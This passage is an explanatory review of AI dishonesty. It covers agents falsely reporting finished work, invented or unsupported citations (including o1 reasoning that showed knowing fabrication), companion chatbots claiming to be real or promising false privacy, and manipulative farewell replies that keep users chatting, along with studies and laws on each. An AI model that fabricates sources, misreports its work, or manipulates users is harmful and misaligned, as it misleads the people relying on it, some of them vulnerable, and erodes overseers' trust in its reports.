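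These reports are still good evidence that false claims of completed work occur in products people use, and they include forms that experimenters might not have thought to test, such as a bureaucracy invented over months. To estimate how often this happens, someone would have to take a random sample of real tasks, including those nobody complained about, and check the agent's report on each task against an independent record of the outcome. The experiments can't replace that sample, because their rates range from 1.6% of runs in Wang and colleagues' ordinary scripted tasks to more than 70% in some of Guo and colleagues' impossible ones. The rate for a particular user depends largely on how often their agent's tools fail and whether the agent can detect the failures.

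## Invented sources and evidence

A language model can invent a reference even when none of its tools has failed. If a user asks for papers on sleep and memory and the model has no search tool, it has only the patterns it learned in training, which are enough to produce a plausible title, list of authors and journal. Search makes invented papers rarer, but a citation to a real paper can still mislead.

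Citations fail in four main ways:

1. The source doesn't exist.
2. The source exists, but the reference gets details such as the authors or the year wrong.
3. The source exists, but it doesn't support the claim.
4. The model says or implies that it consulted the source, but it never opened it.

The first two can be hard to separate, since an invented title may closely resemble a real one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches find no matching publication and some of its details are verifiably fabricated. An incomplete reference to a real paper doesn't count. A looser rule would give a higher hallucination rate for the same papers.

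The fourth failure is in the model's account of its own work, so it can occur even when the claim is true and the source supports it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deceptive behaviour in language models, points out that people who ask about a source's contents may assume the model has looked at the source, even if it answered from memory.

### Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

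*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes how invented references come to look right. Some pair a real journal or conference with a title it never published, some recombine surnames common in the field, and others slightly reword a real paper's title. Each part looks correct, so readers have to search for the whole reference to find out that it doesn't exist. A user who gives a thumbs-up before searching therefore rewards the invented papers along with the real ones.

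Ratings are not the only cause of such guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model typically learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. The paper shows that errors would follow even if every document were accurate. Its argument applies to any model that learns to match how text is distributed, whether or not it predicts word by word.

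The proof compares writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose we test this judge on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Leaving out some correction terms that are usually small, Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging.

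Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard for a model to judge. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of the share that never appear, which the model can only guess. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An obscure paper's authors and year are similarly arbitrary. Consistent with this, *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) mentions a 2025 study by Niimi in which models' references were more accurate for papers with more citations.

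This result applies to models straight after pretraining, when their probabilities tend to match how often things occur. Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", so the result doesn't make invention inevitable. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages that answer.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test and each can reliably answer 60 of the questions. On the other 40, the first model answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 8 right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the second model wins 68 to 60, despite giving 32 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

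They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess that has probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and the guesser's score falls to 68 − 32 = 36. At 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and the score is 68 − 96 = −28.

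The scoring argument explains invented birthdays better than invented references, because a guessed date has some chance of being right, while an invented combination of title, authors and journal has almost none. A grader that looked up every reference would give an invented one no points, though it would not penalise it either. Models probably invent references mostly because some graders don't look them up, or because the models learned to guess on other questions.

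### Inventions that the model's reasoning acknowledged

A model that guesses doesn't necessarily know that its answer is false, and many invented references fit the "bullshit" account, in which the model is indifferent to the truth. In a few cases, however, the chain of thought suggests that the model recognised it was making something up.

The best-known examples come from the system card for o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI (2024) used GPT-4o to read the chain of thought and final answer in 102,443 of o1's responses to artificial prompts. GPT-4o flagged 180 responses as deceptive. In 43 of these, about 0.04% of the total, o1 had made up information and its reasoning contained evidence that it knew it was doing so. This mainly happened when a user asked for articles, books or websites that o1 could not easily verify without internet access.

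In one example, a user who had been discussing detectors asked for relevant papers. According to OpenAI, the model's chain of thought suggested that it knew it could not find references, but the model listed four anyway. The first was a supposed 2018 article in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, which OpenAI could not find in a quick search.

Most of the prompts presumably didn't ask for references, so the rate among those that did could be far higher than 0.04%. The monitor may also have missed cases. It was right 92% of the time on a small test set, but if it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest answers here, it would have flagged about 8,000 responses instead of 180, so its mistakes may have been mostly missed deception. OpenAI found no case in which the model deceived a user for any reason other than to satisfy the request, as we would expect if training had rewarded answers that look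 complete.

### How often the cited sources exist

Early chatbots often invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated.

Systems with search invent sources less often. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers from ten systems released in 2025 or earlier. A program requested each linked page. If the request failed, the program looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and counted the link as hallucinated if it found none. Between 3% and 13% of links were hallucinated, depending on the system.

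Deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that used a simpler search. Google's agent, one of the two in the deep-research group, invented 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three-quarters of the group's total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, so multi-step research doesn't have to produce more invented links.

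The source behind a hallucinated link can still be real. The model may have given the wrong address for a real article, or the page may have existed but the archive never saved it.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applied the same categories to conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had donated. Only 1% to 2% of the links were hallucinated. The researchers also split the answers into claims and used an LLM judge to check each one against the text of the pages. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the system had cited or retrieved, and these claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy.

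### Real sources that don't support the claim

Checking that a link works reveals little about the quality of the evidence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. A program fetched each cited page, and an LLM judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. The table shows results for four of the models.

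| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These support rates may be somewhat too low, because the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. Even so, a reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right topic has learned little about whether the claim is true.

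Models cited sources less accurately when they were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the models' claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked. The researchers suggest that the models were overloaded with information, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, such as longer reports with more detailed claims.

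AI models also commonly cite real sources that only partly support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three Chinese models made to real biomedical papers and trial records. Its main LLM judge rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. The study found no sign that wrong papers were less common in answers that were otherwise well grounded.

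Frontier models still make this kind of mistake. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took research questions from 40 newly accepted conference papers and asked models whether anyone had already studied them. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results. In 43 cases, a model described another paper as answering the question completely or almost completely, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong.

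When the same models checked the cited papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions. In a larger test, which used altered versions of questions from published papers, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions and accepted 230 of 245 correct ones. The models could usually detect the error, but their ordinary answers still contained it. The separate check gave them a narrower question and often more text, so this doesn't show that they intended to mislead.

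The error is also hard to explain as flattery, since researchers would usually rather hear that their idea is new. Greater capability doesn't seem to fix it either. When Zyskind asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the 40 questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, this gap tended to be larger in the more capable ones.

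### Sources that the model never opened

An agent can cite a page after seeing only the snippet in its search results. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the logs behind 65 research reports from each of two systems. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 had opened 19% of the 496 documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2% of 1,458. Luna's snippets had a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. The logs don't show that the models explicitly claimed to have read the pages, but readers of a research report will usually assume its citations rest on more than a snippet.

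Singha Roy and colleagues also measured how often the reports' main conclusions were stronger than the cited evidence. An LLM judge found material overstatement in 29% of Luna's claims and 61% of Sonnet's. When the researchers gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the rates fell to 12% for Luna and 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instruction helped much less. The judgements are partly subjective, and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's warnings. Still, the comparison suggests that skipping the documents contributes to overstatement.

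Deep-research agents sometimes fill gaps with invented evidence. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classified the failures in about 1,000 reports, using language models to label them and experts to check samples. The largest category, with 19% of failures (not 19% of reports), was "strategic content fabrication", meaning unsupported terms, methods or references that make a report look rigorous. "Strategic" implies a purpose, which the classification could not establish.

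The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes two such cases. One system claimed that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, although such specific data isn't public. Another listed 24 references and insisted that it had verified them all, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of original research. This false report of completed work could persuade a reader not to check the references.

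### Invented references in courts, journals and official reports

In the first well-known court case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a database of similar decisions around the world. It contained 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves.

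Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it doesn't measure how often AI tools invent cases. It omits false citations that nobody noticed, and some of its growth may reflect more vigilant courts and opponents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which even legal research tools that retrieve documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

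In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new brief dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of real cases.

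Scientific publishing has the same problem. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in the *Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers, and another that estimated about 146,932 hallucinated citations across four collections of papers in 2025. Some of these citations may have come from paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) or deliberate fraud rather than language models. Invented references have also passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* cites an analysis by Ansari in which every hallucinated citation in the conference's 2025 papers had errors in several bibliographic fields.

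Consultants and governments have also published reports with invented sources. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a A$440,000 report that cited nonexistent research and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The revised report disclosed the use of generative AI. In May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited several studies that did not exist, though the government did not confirm that AI had produced the citations.

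### What automated citation checking can catch

A full check of citations has five steps, and few of the studies above carried out all of them:

1. *Extraction.* A program finds each citation and the sentence it is meant to support.
2. *Existence.* The program looks up the title or identifier in databases such as CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. For a web page, it tries the link and then an archive.
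3. *Details.* It compares the authors, year, journal and identifier with the database record.
4. *Support.* It retrieves the source's text, and a person or an LLM judge decides whether the text supports the sentence.
5. *Access.* It searches the agent's log for evidence that the agent opened the source before citing it.

A program that checks only a citation's title, authors and identifier will approve any real paper, whatever claim it is cited for. If a model cites a genuine study of sleep in mice for a claim about students' exam results, those details will all match, and finding the mismatch requires reading the study. A database also doesn't record which sources the model opened, so only the log can show that the model cited a source without consulting it. The log can't show whether the model used what it read.

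Each step also produces errors. A real source that no database has indexed can look invented, which is why *Testing Our Foundations* followed its database search with repeated manual searches. Checking whether a source supports a claim is difficult when publishers block automated requests. In one test by Rao and colleagues, websites blocked 7% to 17% of links, depending on the model, and most of those sites belonged to academic publishers. An LLM judge can misread a source, so a person needs to check a sample of its decisions.

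Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for checking their own links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but often proposed the same bad links again. The test measured only whether links worked, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with a live page that didn't support the claim. Training a model on that score alone would reward such replacements as much as citations that contain the evidence.

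Zyskind's correction also stops the model from describing cited papers from scratch. A program instead builds the answer from the model's yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of those papers. With this change, GPT-6 Astra plainly identified open questions as open in 95% of its answers, up from 8%. Telling models to state their judgement first raised the average across six systems only from 52% to 63%, because they still went on to exaggerate what earlier papers had done.

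## Companions who are simulated

A user can't check a companion chatbot's "I thought of you all day" the way a reader can look up a suspicious reference. The product is an imitation of a person, and the chatbot may send the same words to users who want role-play and to users who want someone to think about them.

Companion apps commonly disclose somewhere that the user is talking to an AI, but this general disclosure corrects some of a chatbot's claims far better than others.

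### What a label can correct

A user who has read the AI label and remembers it has good reason to disbelieve a chatbot that says "I am a real person." The claim "I am a licensed therapist" is harder to correct, because a user may accept that the therapist is software and still suppose that a professional supervises it, or that it must keep secrets as therapists do. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A user could know that the therapist was an AI and still not know that this promise was empty.

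Other claims are about events, such as "I thought of you all day." This is false whatever one believes about machine minds, because an ordinary chatbot computes a reply when a message arrives and does nothing for that user in between, although its developers may program it to start conversations. Labeling the companion as an AI corrects the claim only for users who know how chatbots run. Other users could accept that the companion is an AI and still imagine that it never stops thinking.

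"I love you" expresses a feeling, and people disagree about whether an AI could have one. Labeling the speaker as an AI therefore leaves users to decide whether it can love them. Companies sometimes encourage users to believe it can. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, quote an app-store description of Replika that promised to make users feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you". This was advertising, so nobody can excuse it as a line spoken in character.

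### A chatbot that insisted it was real

In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character from Meta. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. While hurrying in the dark to catch a train, he fell and injured his head and neck. He died after three days on life support.

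Messenger showed a notice that AI generated the messages, but Reuters found that the first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. Reuters also obtained Meta's internal chatbot standards, which did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real people. Meta declined to comment on the death.

A single case cannot show how often chatbots make this claim, and nobody has shown why this one did. Meta has described training characters for engagement, which could reward such a claim, but a model could also have learned it from human writing. The case does show how a label can fail. The character keeps writing after the notice at the start of a conversation, and a person with a poor memory may remember only what it claimed later.

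### Does the comfort depend on a delusion?

Philosophers were arguing about simulated affection long before chatbots could hold a conversation. Robert Sparrow's *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) concerned robot pets such as Sony's Aibo, which some people hoped would comfort lonely older adults. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The most important benefits of a robot pet come from mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
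2. Owners who benefit much must therefore delude themselves about the relationship.
3. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately.
4. It is therefore wrong to design and sell robots that rely on this delusion or encourage it.

Because of the word "unconsciously", the argument still applies when the robot is labelled as a machine. An owner who says "of course it's a machine" but feels that the dog missed them still counts as deluded. The word also makes the first premise hard to test, because nothing the owner says could refute it.

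People can evidently get some comfort from an AI companion even when they know it isn't a person. De Freitas and colleagues had online workers spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot that the researchers had described as a person. Loneliness scores fell by 6.8 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by 7.1 among those who talked to a real person, while watching YouTube made no clear difference.

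Loneliness scores fell by 9.9 points among people who thought the chatbot was a person. This false belief may therefore add to the effect, but only 32 people in the analysis held it, and they were lonelier to begin with. The analysis excluded about half of the 601 people recruited because they failed a comprehension question, although the results held when the researchers included them.

In another of their experiments, with 1,381 participants, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale. A formal assistant built on the same model reduced it by 2.1 points, and a bot limited to arithmetic, grammar and unit conversion did not reduce it. The companion seemed to help mainly because people felt heard. They rated it 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, and the assistant 25.

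One statement used to measure whether participants felt heard was "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". Sparrow could say that participants who agreed with it had the delusion he meant, since they believed a program had taken their point of view. But they may have meant only that its replies suited them. The questionnaire can't distinguish these meanings, so the experiments count against the simple version of Sparrow's premise but not against the original.

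John Danaher, another philosopher, doubts that displays of feeling are deceptive at all. His *Robot Betrayal* (2020) separates three ways a robot might deceive people. It can mislead them about the outside world, display a feeling or ability that it lacks, or conceal an ability that it has, for instance by looking away while its cameras continue to record. He considers concealment the most serious. His defence of displayed feelings depends on how we judge other people:

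1. We know other people's feelings only through what they say and do.
2. If that evidence is good enough for people, it is good enough for a robot that consistently behaves in the same way.
3. We therefore have no independent grounds for calling such a robot's affection fake.

The second premise is weak for language models. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing about love, so we would expect loving words from them whether or not they feel anything. We can also use evidence from outside the conversation. If the model did no computing for a user all day, its claim to have thought of them is false, however consistently it behaves. A companion also isn't behaving much like a friend if it says "I miss you" to someone who installed the app two minutes ago.

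Danaher's worry about concealment applies well to the false therapist. The chatbot presented the conversation as private, while the company running it kept records of users' chats.

### Joining a fiction

Readers cry over characters they know to be invented, and nobody accuses the novelist of fraud. Defenders of companion apps can make a similar argument:

1. A statement made within a fiction does not deceive people who recognise the fiction.
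2. Users know that the companion is a program and choose to play along.
3. "I missed you" is therefore a line in a story that the user is helping to write.

In the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, a novel or a doll is a prop in a game of pretending, and the player can be truly moved without believing that the story is true. The fiction's defenders can therefore reply to Sparrow that comfort from this kind of play doesn't require delusion.

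The defence is convincing for many users, but it stops applying when a user steps out of the story to ask "are you real?" and the character replies "yes". That answer is not part of a game that both sides recognise, even if every earlier message was. A novel's reader can ask the author whether the book is based on real events, but the user may have only the character to ask.

A harder case is the user who knows that the companion is a program but feels otherwise. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues report a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activity. The warm versions simulated emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and tried to build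 a relationship with the user.

Compared with the cold versions, they increased participants' sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also increased how conscious AI seemed to participants by 11 points and the belief that it really is conscious by about 5, though most participants still thought it was not. A single conversation had no clear effect on that belief a month later.

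These participants knew they were talking to an AI, yet a month of simulated feelings changed what they believed about AI in general. This weakens the fiction defence, because readers don't usually finish a novel more inclined to think its heroine exists. Whether the new beliefs were false depends on the disputed question of machine consciousness, but the AI's warmth was poor evidence for them because the researchers had produced it by turning up a setting.

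### What a convincing imitation would lack

Even if nobody is deceived, the user may be missing something. Robert Nozick introduced the best-known argument for this in 1974. He imagined a machine that stimulates the brain so that a person has any experience they like while floating in a tank. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, these experiences include "loving someone and being loved in return". People who plug in forget having done so. His argument has three steps:

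1. If only our experiences mattered to how well our lives go, we should want to plug in.
2. Most people do not want to.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for us in itself.

If so, being loved is better than the experience of being loved, even when the two feel identical. The third step is an inference that a better explanation could overturn, and experimenters have looked for one. In a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, 84% of participants refused to plug into the machine, but about a third of those who refused seemed to reject the story's assumptions, for example by worrying that the machine would break.

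Another explanation is that people prefer whatever they already have. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, describes how Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. 87% chose to stay when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it meant being a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard still holds, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), that this bias and an aversion to risk may explain why people refuse Nozick's offer. Rowland objects that De Brigard's story introduces the opposite bias, because the machine is now the familiar option.

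Weijers tried to avoid both biases by asking what a stranger called Boris should do after spending half his life in a machine. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences had been artificial, and 54.5% of 82 participants recommended the machine. Rowland repeated the test with 81 people but made the two lives equally happy, and 73 recommended reality.

These are small surveys about an outlandish choice. Their results fit together if people value both happiness and reality and will trade one for the other. On that view, someone with nobody to talk to could sensibly choose a simulated friend, but would have no good reason to choose one over a real friend who gave them equal comfort.

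A simulated companion is most like Nozick's machine when the user no longer knows it is simulated, as when a person with dementia believes that a kind woman writes to them every evening. The fiction defence fails because this user is not pretending, and Sparrow's first premise is probably true of them. Unlike Nozick's volunteers, they may never have agreed to this. Relatives could still argue that the comfort justifies the deception, particularly if the person chose the companion while they could still understand it, but that would not show that the person isn't deceived.

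A chatbot that simulates a dead relative can mislead a user even when it is labeled as a simulation. Suppose a company builds one from a woman's old messages, and her son uses it knowing that she is dead and that a program writes the replies. He learns nothing new from the label, and he may read "I love you" much as he would reread it in her letters. But if the chatbot writes "I forgave you before I died", that is a claim about his mother's life, and he may badly want to know whether it is true. Unless her messages support it, the model has made it up. A more useful disclosure would mark which statements came from her own words.

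### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Better evidence about comfort comes from studies lasting more than one conversation. In a one-week trial by De Freitas and colleagues, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, and 362 only answered questions about their loneliness. Average loneliness in the companion group fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 afterwards. The scores after conversations were clearly lower than the comparison group's on four of the seven days.

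Loneliness also fell over the week in the group that had no companion, so we can't attribute the week-long decline to the chatbot. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes the relief as short-lived because it returned each day but did not build up.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 new university students to text an unfamiliar student, chat with a supportive AI or write one sentence in a journal every day. The researchers measured loneliness at the start and again after two weeks, and only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved its users' mood compared with journalling, which fits the short-lived relief in the earlier trial.

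It also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suggests that students missed the chance to give support as well as receive it. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. The students also had plenty of people around them, so the result may not apply to someone who is housebound.

In a larger trial, researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

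Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. No participants went without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year might explain both changes. With time spent chatting held constant, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own.

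The trial also found that the people who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. News reports often cite this result, but the researchers did not control how long people chatted, so worsening loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial tested a general assistant, and most participants had never used a companion app.

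Two other trials found little lasting effect, good or bad. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional or social health between people who used a warm version of their AI for a month and people who used a cold one. According to De Freitas's review, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to use a companion or play word games for three weeks. It found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

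Kirk and colleagues found that liking and attachment diverged. At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the advantage was 4 points, while sadness at the end of conversations had increased. A developer who trains on ratings of single conversations would see a larger advantage for the warm model than remains after a month.

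Studies of people who chose these products for themselves are less encouraging. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey tended to spend less time with people in person and to report lower wellbeing. These associations were small, and all the measurements behind them came from the second survey, so unhappiness might have caused the heavier use. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

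The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a similar link with loneliness in a survey by Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who questioned 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year. The survey has the same difficulty establishing cause and effect. The trials make it fairly certain that many users' moods improve in the short term. Neither lasting benefit nor lasting harm has been proven for typical users, and averages are little help in understanding the few whose lives come to centre on a companion.

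### "I exist solely for you"

When a user says goodbye, a companion app can either do what the user wants or try to keep the conversation going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps with 200 short conversations each. GPT-4o played the user and ended each conversation with a farewell.

Emotionally manipulative replies followed 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for wellbeing and run as a public benefit corporation, produced none. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the other five, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The difference between apps suggests that companies can avoid this behaviour, though the audit can't show whether the other companies designed it or their models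 learned it.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
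| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The most effective reply aroused curiosity and made no claim about feelings. "I exist solely for you" also worked, but the participants' answers gave no sign that guilt had kept them there. In a sample of people who replied to the manipulative messages, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One told the chatbot that it was going to stop existing and added "lol". People can therefore stay longer without believing that the chatbot needs them, so a reminder that it is an AI might not help them leave.

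De Freitas has since proposed that simulated distress exploits people's urge to care for others, so that leaving feels like abandoning someone. The experiment doesn't yet support this explanation, because it didn't find that guilt played a part. But its participants had talked to the companion only once, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year may react differently. Hiniker's interviews with young adults in relationships with chatbots, some of which claimed to need care, make that plausible.

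### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union now require companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but their rules differ in whom they protect and how often the user must see the notice.

| Law | In force since | Who must be told | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Every user | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours of continued use |
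| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion was human, and every user the company knows is a minor | For minors, a reminder at least every three hours of continued use |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Anyone dealing directly with an AI system, unless its nature is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person | By the first interaction |

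The EU's 2026 amendments left the start date for chatbot disclosure unchanged. They gave companies whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate Article 50 duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

New York and California also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In California, people harmed by a violation can sue, while in New York the attorney general enforces the law.

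New York's repeated notice would have suited the Meta case best, because it repeats the warning after the first one has scrolled off the screen. California and the EU base their tests on what a reasonable or observant person would realise, which is a poor guide to what a man with cognitive impairment believes. The EU Act's introductory text does say that companies should take age and disability into account when a system is meant for vulnerable groups.

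The notices required by the three disclosure rules address the claim "I am a real person", but the rules don't stop a companion from saying that it thought of the user all day or that it will be lonely without them. Another California law, AB 489, covers part of the therapist problem by barring AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The EU Act also prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This prohibition might cover a false invitation that sends a vulnerable man to another city, but it is unlikely to cover a farewell message that keeps someone from leaving for another 26 seconds.

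### What happened to Character.AI's users

The chatbot therapist's promise of privacy began to matter in practice when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company had already settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide among teenagers. State attorneys general told the court about the therapist's promise. By their count, the company's chat histories came from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

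The states wanted conditions on any transfer of this data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft contract contained none of the nine they proposed. In November, 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale.

The company named the winner of the auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, is to buy the app, the brand and the AI models. Its bid is worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the intellectual property. The court will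 consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

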